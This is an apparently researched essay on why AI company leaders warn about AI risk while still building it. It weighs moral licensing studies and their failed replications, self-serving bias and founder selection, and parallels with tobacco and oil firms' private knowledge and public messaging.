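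A public warning could supply either moral credit or a moral credential. An executive who tells a Senate committee that his product might kill people may feel that this honest, awkward admission has earned him credit toward his next launch. Or he may treat the warning as a credential, reasoning that reckless people don't sign statements about extinction, so if he approves a larger training run, it must be a careful one.

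Theorists expect moral credit to fail when the second act is blatantly wrong and directly contradicts the first, because people dislike feeling like hypocrites. They expect credentials to work only if both acts are in the same area of life and people could reasonably disagree about whether the second is wrong. Warning about AI and building it are in the same area, and informed people disagree about whether building it is wrong. So either credit or credentials could help AI leaders justify their work to themselves for now, but neither would probably help if they came to see that work as plainly wrong.

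### Monin and Miller's experiments

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) made the idea famous with three experiments. In the first, an experimenter approached Princeton students on campus, and 200 gave complete answers. One group began by judging whether five rude statements about "most women" were right or wrong, for example that most women are not really smart. A second group judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject. A third group saw no statements. The first group rejected an average of 4.15 statements and the second only 2.49, so the first had a better chance to show that they weren't sexist.

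All the students then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to tour building sites and bargain with foremen, and said whether the job suited a man or a woman better. The students who had rejected the "most" statements favoured a man more than the others did, but only the men showed this difference. They averaged 5.1 after the "most" statements, against 4.4 after the "some" statements and 4.6 after none, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 means the job suits men much better. Women averaged 4.3 or 4.4 in every group, perhaps because the statements had insulted them. To check whether merely reading sexist remarks had made the men more sexist, Monin and Miller asked 39 other men to rate how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting them, and found no effect.

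In the second experiment, 132 students chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. One applicant clearly had the best record, and the researchers varied whether that applicant's photograph showed a white woman, a Black man or a white man. The other four were always white men. Students in the sexism version then answered the cement company question. Those in the racism version imagined being the police chief of a white town with racist officers, and said whether a vacancy better suited a Black or a white recruit. Students who had first been given the chance to pick a woman or a Black man were more willing to say that the second job suited a man or a white recruit.

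The third experiment tested whether people need an audience that knows about their good deed. It repeated the police version with 30 students, but a second experimenter gave some of them the police question, as if for a separate study. These students answered almost exactly like those who dealt with one experimenter throughout.

| Experiment | Students | Average with credentials | Average without |
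|---|---:|---|---|
| 1. Rejecting sexist statements | 200 | 4.8 | 4.3 after "some" statements, 4.5 after none |
| 2. Choosing the best applicant | 132 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 3. Changing the audience | 30 | 4.9 with one experimenter, 4.8 with two | 4.2 |

Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves. In their view, the credentials made people more comfortable expressing a preference they already had, rather than making them want to discriminate. Choosing the best-qualified applicant takes no sacrifice and proves very little, yet the students acted as though it had shown they weren't prejudiced. If that is right, a leader could get a credential from something as easy as signing the 22-word statement of 2023. But the third experiment had only about ten students in each group, which is very little evidence for a claim about human nature.

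### How the evidence has fared

Psychologists usually express the size of such an effect as Cohen's d:

d = (average of the licensed group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31 standard deviations (d = 0.31). At that size, the average person who has just done something good behaves worse than about 62 percent of people who haven't, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

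An effect this small is hard to detect in a small study. A researcher would need about 330 people, in two equal groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, but the studies in the analysis averaged 81. When most studies are too small, the ones that find an effect tend to overestimate its size, and journals are more likely to publish those. Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

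Larger studies have mostly found little or no licensing. A project across many laboratories repeated Monin and Miller's first experiment with 3,134 people and found licensing, but with a d of 0.15, against 0.87 in the original. It did not find the difference between men and women, though *Be careful what you wish for* (2016) points out that the original theory had never predicted one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the second experiment with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero for race (0.02 to 0.08) and reversed for sex (−0.50 to −0.38), so people who could pick a woman first were then less inclined to favour a man.

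*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest check of the licensing literature. Students in a doctoral seminar drew studies from it at random and reran them online with two and a half times as many participants. Licensing appeared in 73 percent of the original findings but only 8 percent of the 25 new ones. Another 72 percent of the new findings showed no clear effect, and 20 percent showed moral consistency, in which one good deed leads to another.

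Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to estimate what the average moral licensing effect would be if every study had been published. They started with 76 effects that averaged 0.27 and corrected them in two ways. Small studies reported larger effects, so one method extended that trend to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, which was −0.05, or essentially no effect. The other method estimated how likely journals are to print unimpressive results, and gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspect that the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

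The theory could still hold if people license themselves mainly when someone is watching. In the newest of these meta-analyses, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) sorted experiments by whether participants knew that others would see what they did. The meta-analysis included 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, though some experiments did not report enough detail to be sorted. The table uses Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for sample size. The Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect, so a value below 1 favours no effect.

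| Were participants observed? | Effects | People | g before correction for publication bias | g after correction | Bayes factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clearly | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 9.14 |
| Partly or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| No | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

This would explain why the online replications failed, since nobody watches a person filling in a form at home. It also makes sense because someone with a good reputation can get away with behaving a little worse in front of people who know about it. The heads of AI companies are watched very closely. But the result for observed participants rests on 546 people, and the plausible values after correction range from 0.00 to 0.79. The comparison is also between separate experiments, which may differ in more than whether participants were observed. The hypothesis is promising but needs a direct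 test with a large sample.

In Monin and Miller's third experiment, the second experimenter knew nothing of the students' earlier choice. That counts against a pure reputation account, but the students still had someone waiting for their answers, so the experiment is weaker evidence against the effect of an audience than it seems.

The meta-analysis by Ferguson and colleagues covers 217 effects, including some from experiments that nobody had thought of as tests of licensing. They found reliable licensing only where researchers measured something bad, such as cheating, rather than a failure to do good (g = 0.25). In studies where people first agreed to a small charitable request and then faced a larger one, the first good deed made the second more likely, and this effect was larger (0.44). It is at least as good a model of an AI leader's public record as licensing is. In 2023, Altman, Amodei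 and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that required nothing of them, and in September 2026 all three endorsed a slowdown. The danger had also become more obvious by then, so they may not have been acting for the sake of consistency, but licensing would not lead one to expect this pattern.

### Disclosure, good works and misconduct

The laboratory tasks are very different from running a company. Some other studies come closer, including those of people who stand to gain from the advice they give.

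In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. Advisers paid for the accuracy of the guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more for higher guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers weren't told about this incentive and about $24 when they were. The guessers discounted the advice once they knew about the conflict of interest, but by too little to make up for the extra bias.

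Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offer two explanations. Advisers may have felt justified in misleading a listener who had been warned, or they may have exaggerated more because they expected him to discount what they said. Only the first is licensing, and the coin jar experiment can't distinguish between them. An AI leader's warning is also a disclosure, though of a danger rather than a conflict of interest. After warning the public and asking Congress to act, he might feel that the next step is someone else's responsibility. But in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and the prospect of disclosing it led many of them to avoid it.

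A company's good works may also affect the people inside it. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017), John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 people online to transcribe short texts, and paid part of the wage in advance. When workers were told that the employer would also give money to charity, 20 percent more of them cheated, for instance by taking the advance without doing the job properly. Cheating was most common when the gift was presented as made on the workers' behalf, as a licensing account predicts. The job was real and the workers didn't know they were in an experiment, so this is better evidence than most laboratory studies provide. But the workers did short jobs for an employer they would never meet, and the employer was the one they cheated, whereas an AI company that took too many risks would endanger everyone else.

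The evidence for whole companies is only correlational. In *License to Ill* (2013), Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong followed 49 Fortune 500 firms and found that those with a better record of social responsibility went on to behave more irresponsibly towards employees, customers or other stakeholders. The link was stronger where the chief executive made a point of displaying his morality in public, as some AI leaders seem to do. But the sample was small, and companies that saw trouble coming might have started their good works early.

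People seem to seek moral credentials before doing something that might look wrong. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) found that participants who expected to turn down a Black job candidate first tried to show that they weren't racist. An executive who knew that a risky release was coming might likewise give a speech about risk beforehand, without quite noticing why. Warnings would then cluster before launches, as they would if they were marketing, so we couldn't distinguish the two explanations by timing alone.

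The nearest parallel to a public warning is what organisational psychologists call ethical voice, when an employee speaks up about ethics at work. Two studies of it reach nearly opposite conclusions. *Speaking up, acting out* (2026) surveyed employees in Taiwan and found that people who spoke up felt they had earned moral credit, and that those who felt this behaved less ethically later. The link was strongest when a supervisor had thanked them and they felt less accountable for what they did. Huang, Carnevale and colleagues (2024), in *Fulfilling Moral Duty or Prioritizing Moral Image?*, found that speaking up made people feel more responsible for ethical matters, which restrained them, but also made them anxious about their reputation and led them to advertise their virtue. Neither study assigned people at random to speak up. If both results are real, accountability may explain the difference.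 In that case, a chief executive whom admirers thank for his candour, and who answers to hardly anyone, would be at greater risk of behaving less ethically after giving a warning.

A leader may also feel licensed by good deeds that other people do. The Psychologist describes a field study of 250 managers, in which those who drew moral credit from their staff's good conduct were more likely to misbehave, for example by blaming a colleague for their own errors. Several AI companies employ safety researchers whom outsiders respect. A leader could feel better about a fast release because those researchers work at his company, whether or not he takes their advice.

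### The belief that one's own company is safest

Unlike moral licensing, which starts from a good deed, a self-serving belief requires only a personal interest and evidence that can be read in more than one way.

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe the classic experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). They and their colleagues gave pairs of students the papers from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the judge's award, with a cash bonus for a close guess, and said what settlement would be fair. Both students lost money if they failed to settle.

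Although both sides had read the same pages, plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 higher than defendants on average, and their idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle. The students had sincerely come to believe what suited them. The guesses weren't a bargaining tactic, because the other side never saw them and a wrong guess meant losing the bonus.

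In a later version, some students learned which side they were on only after reading the papers. Six percent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 28 percent of pairs who knew their roles from the start. So the bias arises mostly while people are reading. People who know which conclusion they need give more weight to the facts that support it, and they can't correct for this afterwards. Telling students about the bias did not help, but asking them to write down the weaknesses of their own case cut the failure rate from 35 to 4 percent.

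Professionals behave the same way. Babcock and Loewenstein also asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which neighbouring districts were comparable to their own for setting pay. Average salaries were about $700 higher in the districts the union presidents listed than in those the board presidents listed, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more.

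The head of an AI company is like a student in a mock lawsuit who learned which side he was on before reading the case file. Since founding the company, he has read papers on AI risk and reports of rivals' accidents as the person responsible for his own company. Deciding which company is safest is also a much vaguer task than estimating a damages award. One company publishes more safety research, another has better security, a third releases less, and he can decide for himself which of these matters most. No judge will ever rule on whether he is right. Several leaders can therefore each believe that their company is the safest without lying.

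One of them could still be right, and they could disagree without being biased. A chief executive sees his own company's precautions in detail, including the dangerous ideas it dropped, but knows only what his rivals publish, so he might rate his own company higher on that evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein could rule out this explanation because they gave both sides the same papers and chose the roles at random, which nobody has done with AI companies.

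A worried leader who accepts the replacement argument already sees quitting as useless. If he also believes his replacement would be more careless, quitting seems irresponsible. His salary, his fortune and his colleagues' respect then depend on his judgement of his rivals' characters, and people made that kind of judgement badly in the bargaining experiments.

The experiments also suggest a remedy. Each leader could write down the strongest argument that his own company makes the world less safe. Amodei took a small step in this direction in November when he admitted that being in front speeds up the whole field. The exercise would be more informative if the leaders exchanged drafts and let a rival's safety staff grade them.

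### Who ends up running an AI company

Even if nobody at these companies had ever deceived themselves, their leaders would still be unusually confident that building AI was a good idea. People who think AI is too dangerous to build don't found AI companies. If they work at one, they leave, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. Investors would also be unlikely to give billions of dollars to someone who thought their own company should not exist.

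An invented example shows how strong this filter can be. Suppose 100 people have the talent to start an AI company, and one more company would do harm, scored as −1. Each person estimates the effect honestly and is as likely to guess too low as too high, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About 16 of them will conclude by chance that their company would do good, and only those 16 go ahead. Their average estimate of the benefit is about +0.5. An observer who interviewed these founders would find them sincere and thoughtful, even though all 16 were wrong.

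Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. They recommend that anyone in this position ask why the others held back. The example assumes that a new company does harm. If it does good, selecting for optimism is harmless. The example also assumes that people judge independently, but founders talk to one another and read the same blogs.

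Selection can favor a person who puts the chance of disaster at 25 percent, as long as he believes that his taking part lowers it. So we should expect the people at the top to combine alarm about AI with confidence in themselves, and several of them fit that description. The job could also have produced this combination by wearing away ordinary self-doubt, and an outsider who meets them only after they are famous can't tell which happened.

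### What would count as evidence

No published study seems to have tested moral licensing in AI leaders. *Entitlement in the polity* (2026) applies the idea to chief executives who speak out on political questions, but it is a theoretical essay. People who explain the AI companies' behaviour by licensing mostly point out that the leaders warn and then build, which shows only that the two occur together. Licensing would mean that warning causes leaders to take more risk than they would have taken if they had kept quiet.

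Dates alone won't establish moral licensing. If tests in March reveal that a new model has dangerous abilities, the chief executive may warn about them in April and release the model in May, but he might have released it then even without giving the warning. Researchers could instead study warnings whose dates somebody else chose, such as testimony to a congressional committee, and compare the company's decisions just before and just after. Day-by-day records can also help. PsyPost's *When the boss's ethical behavior breaks bad* (2016) reports research that linked leaders' ethical conduct on one day to abusive behaviour towards staff on the next. The reported explanation was partly licensing and partly mental exhaustion, so even a clear sequence can have more than one cause. There are also far too few AI leaders for statistical analysis.

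Their employees are more numerous. A willing company could run an experiment on the staff who review models before release:

1. It would choose half of them at random and invite them to sign a public statement about AI risk shortly before a review. The other half would receive the invitation afterwards.
2. All of them would read the same files on several models, some with serious faults that the researchers had planted, and vote on whether to release each one.
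3. Half of each group would vote in front of colleagues, and half in secret.
4. The researchers would compare everyone invited early with everyone invited late, whether or not they signed, because the people who choose to sign probably differ from the others to begin with.

If the early group voted to release more of the faulty models, that would indicate licensing, while voting to release fewer would indicate consistency. Comparing the public and secret votes would also test whether licensing needs an audience.

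The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. The experiment would need about 1,400 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, the figure from the large replication. If only half of those invited signed, the average effect would halve and the number needed would rise to about 5,600. No company has that many release reviewers, so several companies would have to take part, and the files would have to stand in for real decisions. A null result from a smaller experiment would be very weak evidence that there is no effect.

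### What each account predicts

If moral licensing matters, AI leaders should take more risks soon after giving a warning, especially one that won them praise, and the effect should fade. Leaders who don't warn should also be more careful than those who do, other things being equal. Meta doesn't fit this prediction well, since it has raced to build AI even though none of its leaders signed the 2023 statement. So a company can race without its leaders warning of catastrophe, though warnings might still make racing easier.

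If leaders' beliefs are self-serving, their opinions would follow their interests. An executive who moved to a rival would soon come to believe that the rival is the more careful company. Leaders would excuse conduct in their own company that they condemn in others, and a leader whose company abandoned a safety pledge would sincerely believe that the pledge had become unwise. Such a leader would say the same thing in private as in public, unlike one who warns of catastrophe as marketing. He would also be reluctant to accept proof that rivals had slowed down, even if it satisfied a neutral expert, unlike a leader who is only waiting for rivals to slow down.

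If selection is the main cause, the leaders should have held their opinions before they took their jobs. Letters, posts and interviews from before they had any stake in an AI company should show the same confidence that they could make things safer, and that confidence should not have grown with their shareholdings. People who became more pessimistic would leave rather than change their minds back, so a company's remaining staff could become more confident on average over the years even if none of them changed their opinion.

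## Tobacco and oil companies: private knowledge and public denial

Outsiders can rarely check what a chief executive believes while he is running the company. In the tobacco and oil industries they eventually could, because lawsuits, journalists and archives made internal papers public. Cigarette makers and Exxon understood the danger of their products but told the public it was unproven. AI leaders differ in telling the public that their products could be catastrophic, although people who distrust the AI companies often cite these industries as precedents. The closer precedents are Philip Morris after 1999 and Shell in 1991, which both publicly admitted the danger and kept selling their products.

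### What the tobacco companies knew

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research on smoking and lung cancer for his employer and found that it tended to confirm a link. That December the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them to support science rather than shun it, because they could use research to sow doubt.

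On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to treat people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business", said they believed their products were not injurious, and announced a committee to pay for research. A reader at the time couldn't have told whether they meant it. The evidence of harm was new and some independent scientists doubted it, so an honest company might have published a similar statement.

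That reading became harder to defend as the companies learned more. Three British tobacco scientists toured American companies and laboratories in 1958 and reported that nearly everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1961 Helmut Wakeham, a research director at Philip Morris, gave colleagues a list of carcinogens in cigarette smoke. Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in July 1963 that the company was in the business of "selling nicotine, an addictive drug". That month the company's head of public relations was dreading a report on smoking by the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health official. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) quotes him telling colleagues that the industry was in a "grave crisis".

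The Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Five years later, a Brown & Williamson executive summed up the industry's response in a memo. "Doubt is our product," he wrote, because it was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. He did not suggest that those facts were wrong. In 1994, 31 years after Yeaman's memo, the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to a congressional committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

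The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a law written to fight organised crime. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2009, writing that the case did not concern "accidental falsehoods or sincere attempts to persuade". The companies could not excuse their statements as self-serving beliefs, because their own papers showed they had known the statements were false.

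### Philip Morris changes its mind

In 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website that medical opinion overwhelmingly blamed smoking for lung cancer. A year later it became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine was addictive (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, 2018). It also paid for programmes to help smokers quit. *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* (McDaniel, Lown and Malone, 2017) traces the company's interest in helping young smokers to the threat of regulation. Philip Morris asked Congress to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes while continuing to sell them. By then it looked much like an AI company that warns of disaster, funds safety research and asks for laws while continuing to release models.

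We know much more about Philip Morris's reasons for supporting regulation, because a 1998 settlement with 46 states required the largest tobacco companies to make public the internal documents from their lawsuits. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched these documents and found that the company wanted FDA regulation as part of a wider effort to repair its image, which was damaging its share price, political influence and staff morale. Supporting the FDA let it present itself as a reasonable maker of risky products. McDaniel and Malone warned that this might protect the company from lawsuits and give smokers the impression that its cigarettes were becoming safer. Philip Morris had reason to expect that impression, since its own market research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead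 people to believe cigarettes can be safe (UCSF, 2005).

Glantz and colleagues also cite the plan for Project Sunrise, an 11-year effort that began in 1996 to restore the company's reputation as a "responsible company", and a 1998 legal paper. The paper proposed that adults continue to accept the inherent risks of smoking while the government took over informing them. Glantz and colleagues read the proposal as an attempt to move liability away from the company.

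Congress passed the law in June 2009. The FDA gained the power to set standards for cigarettes and restrict their marketing, and the law banned most flavourings and required large graphic warnings. But it also contained several provisions that suited the industry:

- The FDA could not ban cigarettes or require nicotine levels of zero.
- The ban on flavourings left out menthol.
- States could not set their own standards for tobacco products, except on fire safety.
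- Products on the market by 15 February 2007 did not need the approval that new ones did.
- Tobacco manufacturers and growers received three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee.

The last provision worried Glantz and colleagues because of an earlier government panel, a National Cancer Institute working group set up in 1968. Judge Kessler found that tobacco representatives had used their places on it to track the government's plans and obstruct animal tests of cigarettes.

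R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the 2009 law, and its opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after the main brand of Philip Morris, which sold about half of all American cigarettes. Limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to win over Marlboro smokers, and a new brand would need an approval that Marlboro didn't. This closely fits what economists call raising rivals' costs.

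Yet Glantz and colleagues observe that even a perfect public health law would have helped Philip Morris, because it would tend to preserve the existing market, which Philip Morris led. If any effective law benefits the leading company, we can't infer from the benefit why the company supported the law. The planning documents are much better evidence of its motive.

The tobacco story also suggests another reason a company might warn people of a danger, which is to protect itself from lawsuits. The first federal law on cigarettes, passed in 1965, put warnings on packets but stopped states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising. Glantz and colleagues write that the warnings then became an important defence in court, since a company could argue that the smoker had known the risk. A warning of extinction would make a poor legal defence, because most of the victims would never have agreed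 to take the risk and nobody would survive to sue. It could be more useful against lawsuits from customers or shareholders over smaller losses.

### Exxon's forecasts

*Social Studies of Science and denialism* (2026) describes the tobacco campaign as a model that other industries adopted. Exxon is the best-known example, though it was never as secretive about its science as the tobacco companies.

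In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's top managers on the warming that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could cause. Exxon then built up its own climate research. By 1982 its managers were reading an internal briefing, marked proprietary, that graphed expected temperatures over the next century.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by company researchers, and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues. The other four came from outside research that company scientists had reported to managers or reproduced in papers.

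The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019, in two ways. The first was simply the warming per decade. The second allowed for the fact that a forecaster might understand the climate but guess wrongly how much fuel people would burn. It used the amount of warming for a given increase in radiative forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap:

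warming implied by doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A projection passed if it did not differ significantly from what happened, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Some of the 16 projections were high and low versions from the same graph, so Supran and colleagues also counted the 12 separate graphs and tables.

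| Comparison | Projections that passed, out of 16 | Graphs and tables that passed, out of 12 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warming per decade | 10 (63%) | 10 (83%) |
| Warming for a given forcing | 12 (75%) | 9 (75%) |

A vague projection passes this kind of test more easily than a precise one, because wide error bars overlap with more outcomes. The researchers therefore also calculated a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of predicting no change)

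For example, if the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade, a prediction of 0.25°C would have a quarter of the error of a prediction of no warming, and would score 75 percent. The company's projections averaged 67 percent on both comparisons, and those from its own models averaged 72 and 75 percent. Academic and government models of the period averaged 69 percent. The three forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent on warming per decade.

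Exxon's scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years, and the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on the climate. In public, the company's leaders disregarded this work. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections relied on "completely unproven" models or on speculation. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450. Exxon's 1982 graph had implied that it would be 1.3°C warmer.

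These scores measure how good Exxon's science turned out to be. Its managers didn't know in 1982 that the forecasts would succeed, so the scores don't quite measure how confident they should have been then. But the company's projections had a range of uncertainty similar to that of academic ones, and that range excluded zero warming.

Nobody can score an AI leader's estimate of the chance of extinction in this way, but shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. By September 2027, for example, we will know whether a swarm of AI agents has taken over much of the internet, as Amodei feared it might.

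### What Exxon told newspaper readers

Exxon has defended itself by pointing out that it published its climate research openly. On its website, it lists more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists and invites people to read its internal documents. Supran and Oreskes did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017). They read 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company formed by their 1999 merger, and recorded whether each one presented global warming as real and caused by people. The documents included 36 "advertorials" from the *New York Times*, which were paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles.

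The researchers had to decide which doubts were unreasonable, because good scientists were still unsure in the early years. In documents up to 1990, they excused doubts about whether the world was warming, and in documents up to 1995, doubts about whether people were the cause. The IPCC reached its own conclusions on these two questions in 1990 and 1995.

| Type of document | Number that took a position | Share that accepted human-caused warming |
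|---|---:|---:|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications | 35 | 66% |
| Internal documents | 20 | 80% |
| Advertorials | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81 percent expressed only doubt. In one of these, published in 1997 before governments met to negotiate the Kyoto climate treaty, Mobil told readers that "the science is not conclusive". Another, published in 2000, used a graph of temperatures in the Sargasso Sea to suggest that recent warming was natural. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who produced the data, called this very misleading.

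The figure of 80 percent for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt, because all but two of the documents date from before the IPCC's 1990 report. Without that allowance, only 17 percent accepted human-caused warming outright, while 61 percent both accepted and doubted it. Exxon's managers were reading that warming was likely and that much remained uncertain, which was a fair account of the science at the time. The peer-reviewed publications are a better comparison with the advertorials, because many appeared in the same years.

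In 2020 Vijay Swarup, Exxon's vice president for research and development, replied in the journal that had published the study. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* describes his objections. He argued that Supran and Oreskes had used Mobil's advertisements as evidence against Exxon, although the companies were separate until 1999. He also said that they had examined a small number of advertorials that the campaign group Greenpeace had selected, and cited an outside review that criticised their method.

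Swarup's first objection was the strongest, because a company can't hide knowledge it doesn't have. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered it with a Mobil report from 1983. In the report, Mobil's staff wrote that doubling carbon dioxide might warm the world by 3 to 6°F and that, if these estimates were right, rising seas could flood many coastal cities. They also warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Exxon had paid for the outside review to help defend itself against lawsuits, and Swarup had not disclosed the payment.

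To answer the complaint about selection, Supran and Oreskes searched newspaper archives and examined 1,448 advertisements. Only 39 of those from 1989 to 2004 took a position on whether people were causing global warming, and 72 percent of these expressed doubt. This was slightly lower than the original figure of 81 percent and did not change the conclusion. The merged company had also published doubts under its own name. Exxon's defenders note that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has supported campaigns against the company, helped pay for the 2017 study. The funding is a reason to check the counts, and readers can do so because Supran and Oreskes published the quotations behind them.

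Exxon told different audiences different things. It published its research in scientific journals, but in advertisements it told newspaper readers that the science was unsettled. We can therefore look for a gap between what a company knows and what it tells people by comparing its statements to different audiences in the same year, as well as by examining secret documents.

### Shell's report and film

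Shell's history is more useful for understanding the AI companies, because Shell itself warned the public. In 1986 Shell employees completed a confidential study, *The Greenhouse Effect*, which the company issued internally two years later (Jacobs, Griffiths et al., 1988). They wrote that carbon dioxide could double by the third quarter of the twenty-first century, and that the best models predicted this would cause 1.3 to 3.3°C of warming. They warned that the changes could be larger than any in the past 12,000 years, and that by the time anyone could detect the warming, "it could be too late to take effective countermeasures". They nevertheless concluded that no immediate action was needed to prevent it.

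Their reasons resemble those in AI companies' essays. A country that acted alone would have little incentive to do so, because it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone else. The world had no means of making a common energy policy, and developing countries were unlikely to hold back their growth. They argued that the energy industry should help but not carry the "main burden", because only governments could ultimately deal with the problem. This describes a coordination failure quite accurately. Jacobs and colleagues also noted that Shell had a reputation to consider, and listed alternative fuels and forestry among the possible business opportunities.

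In 1991 Shell released *Climate of Concern*, a 28-minute film about global warming. Common Dreams (2017) reports that it warned of extreme weather, famines and mass displacement. Shell made it for the public, particularly for schools and universities, according to a *Guardian* article republished by Camden Cyclists (2019). The narrator accepted that global warming was not yet certain, but said that many people saw action now as "the only safe insurance". In this case, the public warning was more urgent than the confidential study.

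Shell then kept expanding. It invested in Canada's oil sands, which produce unusually high emissions per barrel, and spent about $7 billion looking for oil off Alaska before giving up in 2015. *A Crack in the Shell*, a critical report by the Center for International Environmental Law, adds that the company belonged to trade groups that campaigned against climate policy. By 1994, a Shell review of climate science was putting more weight on the uncertainties in the science. DeSmog, a website that investigates the oil industry, found that Shell's public report for 1997 reproduced the film's cover as an example of its award-winning documentaries. The passage listed the films' subjects as deforestation, water, soil erosion and poverty, but did not mention climate change.

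A sincere company in a coordination failure might well have kept producing oil. Jacobs and colleagues calculated that the fuels Shell sold in 1984 produced 4 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from combustion. If Shell had cut those sales by a quarter, these emissions would have fallen by at most 1 percent, and by less once other producers had replaced some of the oil. The argument that competitors would replace any lost output was probably stronger for Shell than it is for a leading AI company, because many companies can pump oil but only a few can train a frontier model.

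But that argument excuses only the production, not Shell's payments to trade groups that fought rules that would have bound its rivals too. Shell left one of these groups, the Global Climate Coalition, in 1998 because they disagreed over the Kyoto treaty. That counts in its favour, though it came seven years after the film.

### Exxon and the carbon tax

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence that it wants the rule if nobody expects it to pass. In January 2009 Exxon's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that a carbon tax would be a better way to cut emissions than the tradable permits Congress was then considering. The permit bill passed the House of Representatives that June but never passed the Senate. Exxon went on supporting a tax, and in 2017 it joined the Climate Leadership Council, which proposed one starting at $40 a tonne. The next year it promised $1 million over two years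 to a campaign for the plan, which was about 0.005% of its 2018 profit of $20.8 billion.

In May 2021 Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist in Washington, had a video call with people who posed as recruitment consultants but were working for Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit. Channel 4 News broadcast the recording in June. McCoy said that a carbon tax was not going to happen, and that backing one "gives us a talking point" when people asked what the company supported. He also said that Exxon had fought some of the science and joined "shadow groups" to oppose early efforts on climate change.

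Darren Woods, Exxon's chief executive, apologised and said the remarks did not represent the company's position. The Climate Leadership Council suspended Exxon's membership in August. McCoy may have exaggerated, since he thought he was impressing a possible employer, and one lobbyist's remarks can't prove what every executive believed. But he worked on this subject, and his account fits the company's small spending on the tax better than its official position does.

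The episode also shows why a proposal's merits can't establish whether its supporter is sincere. Many economists with no ties to the oil industry favour a carbon tax, but Exxon could safely ask for one as long as it expected Congress to refuse.

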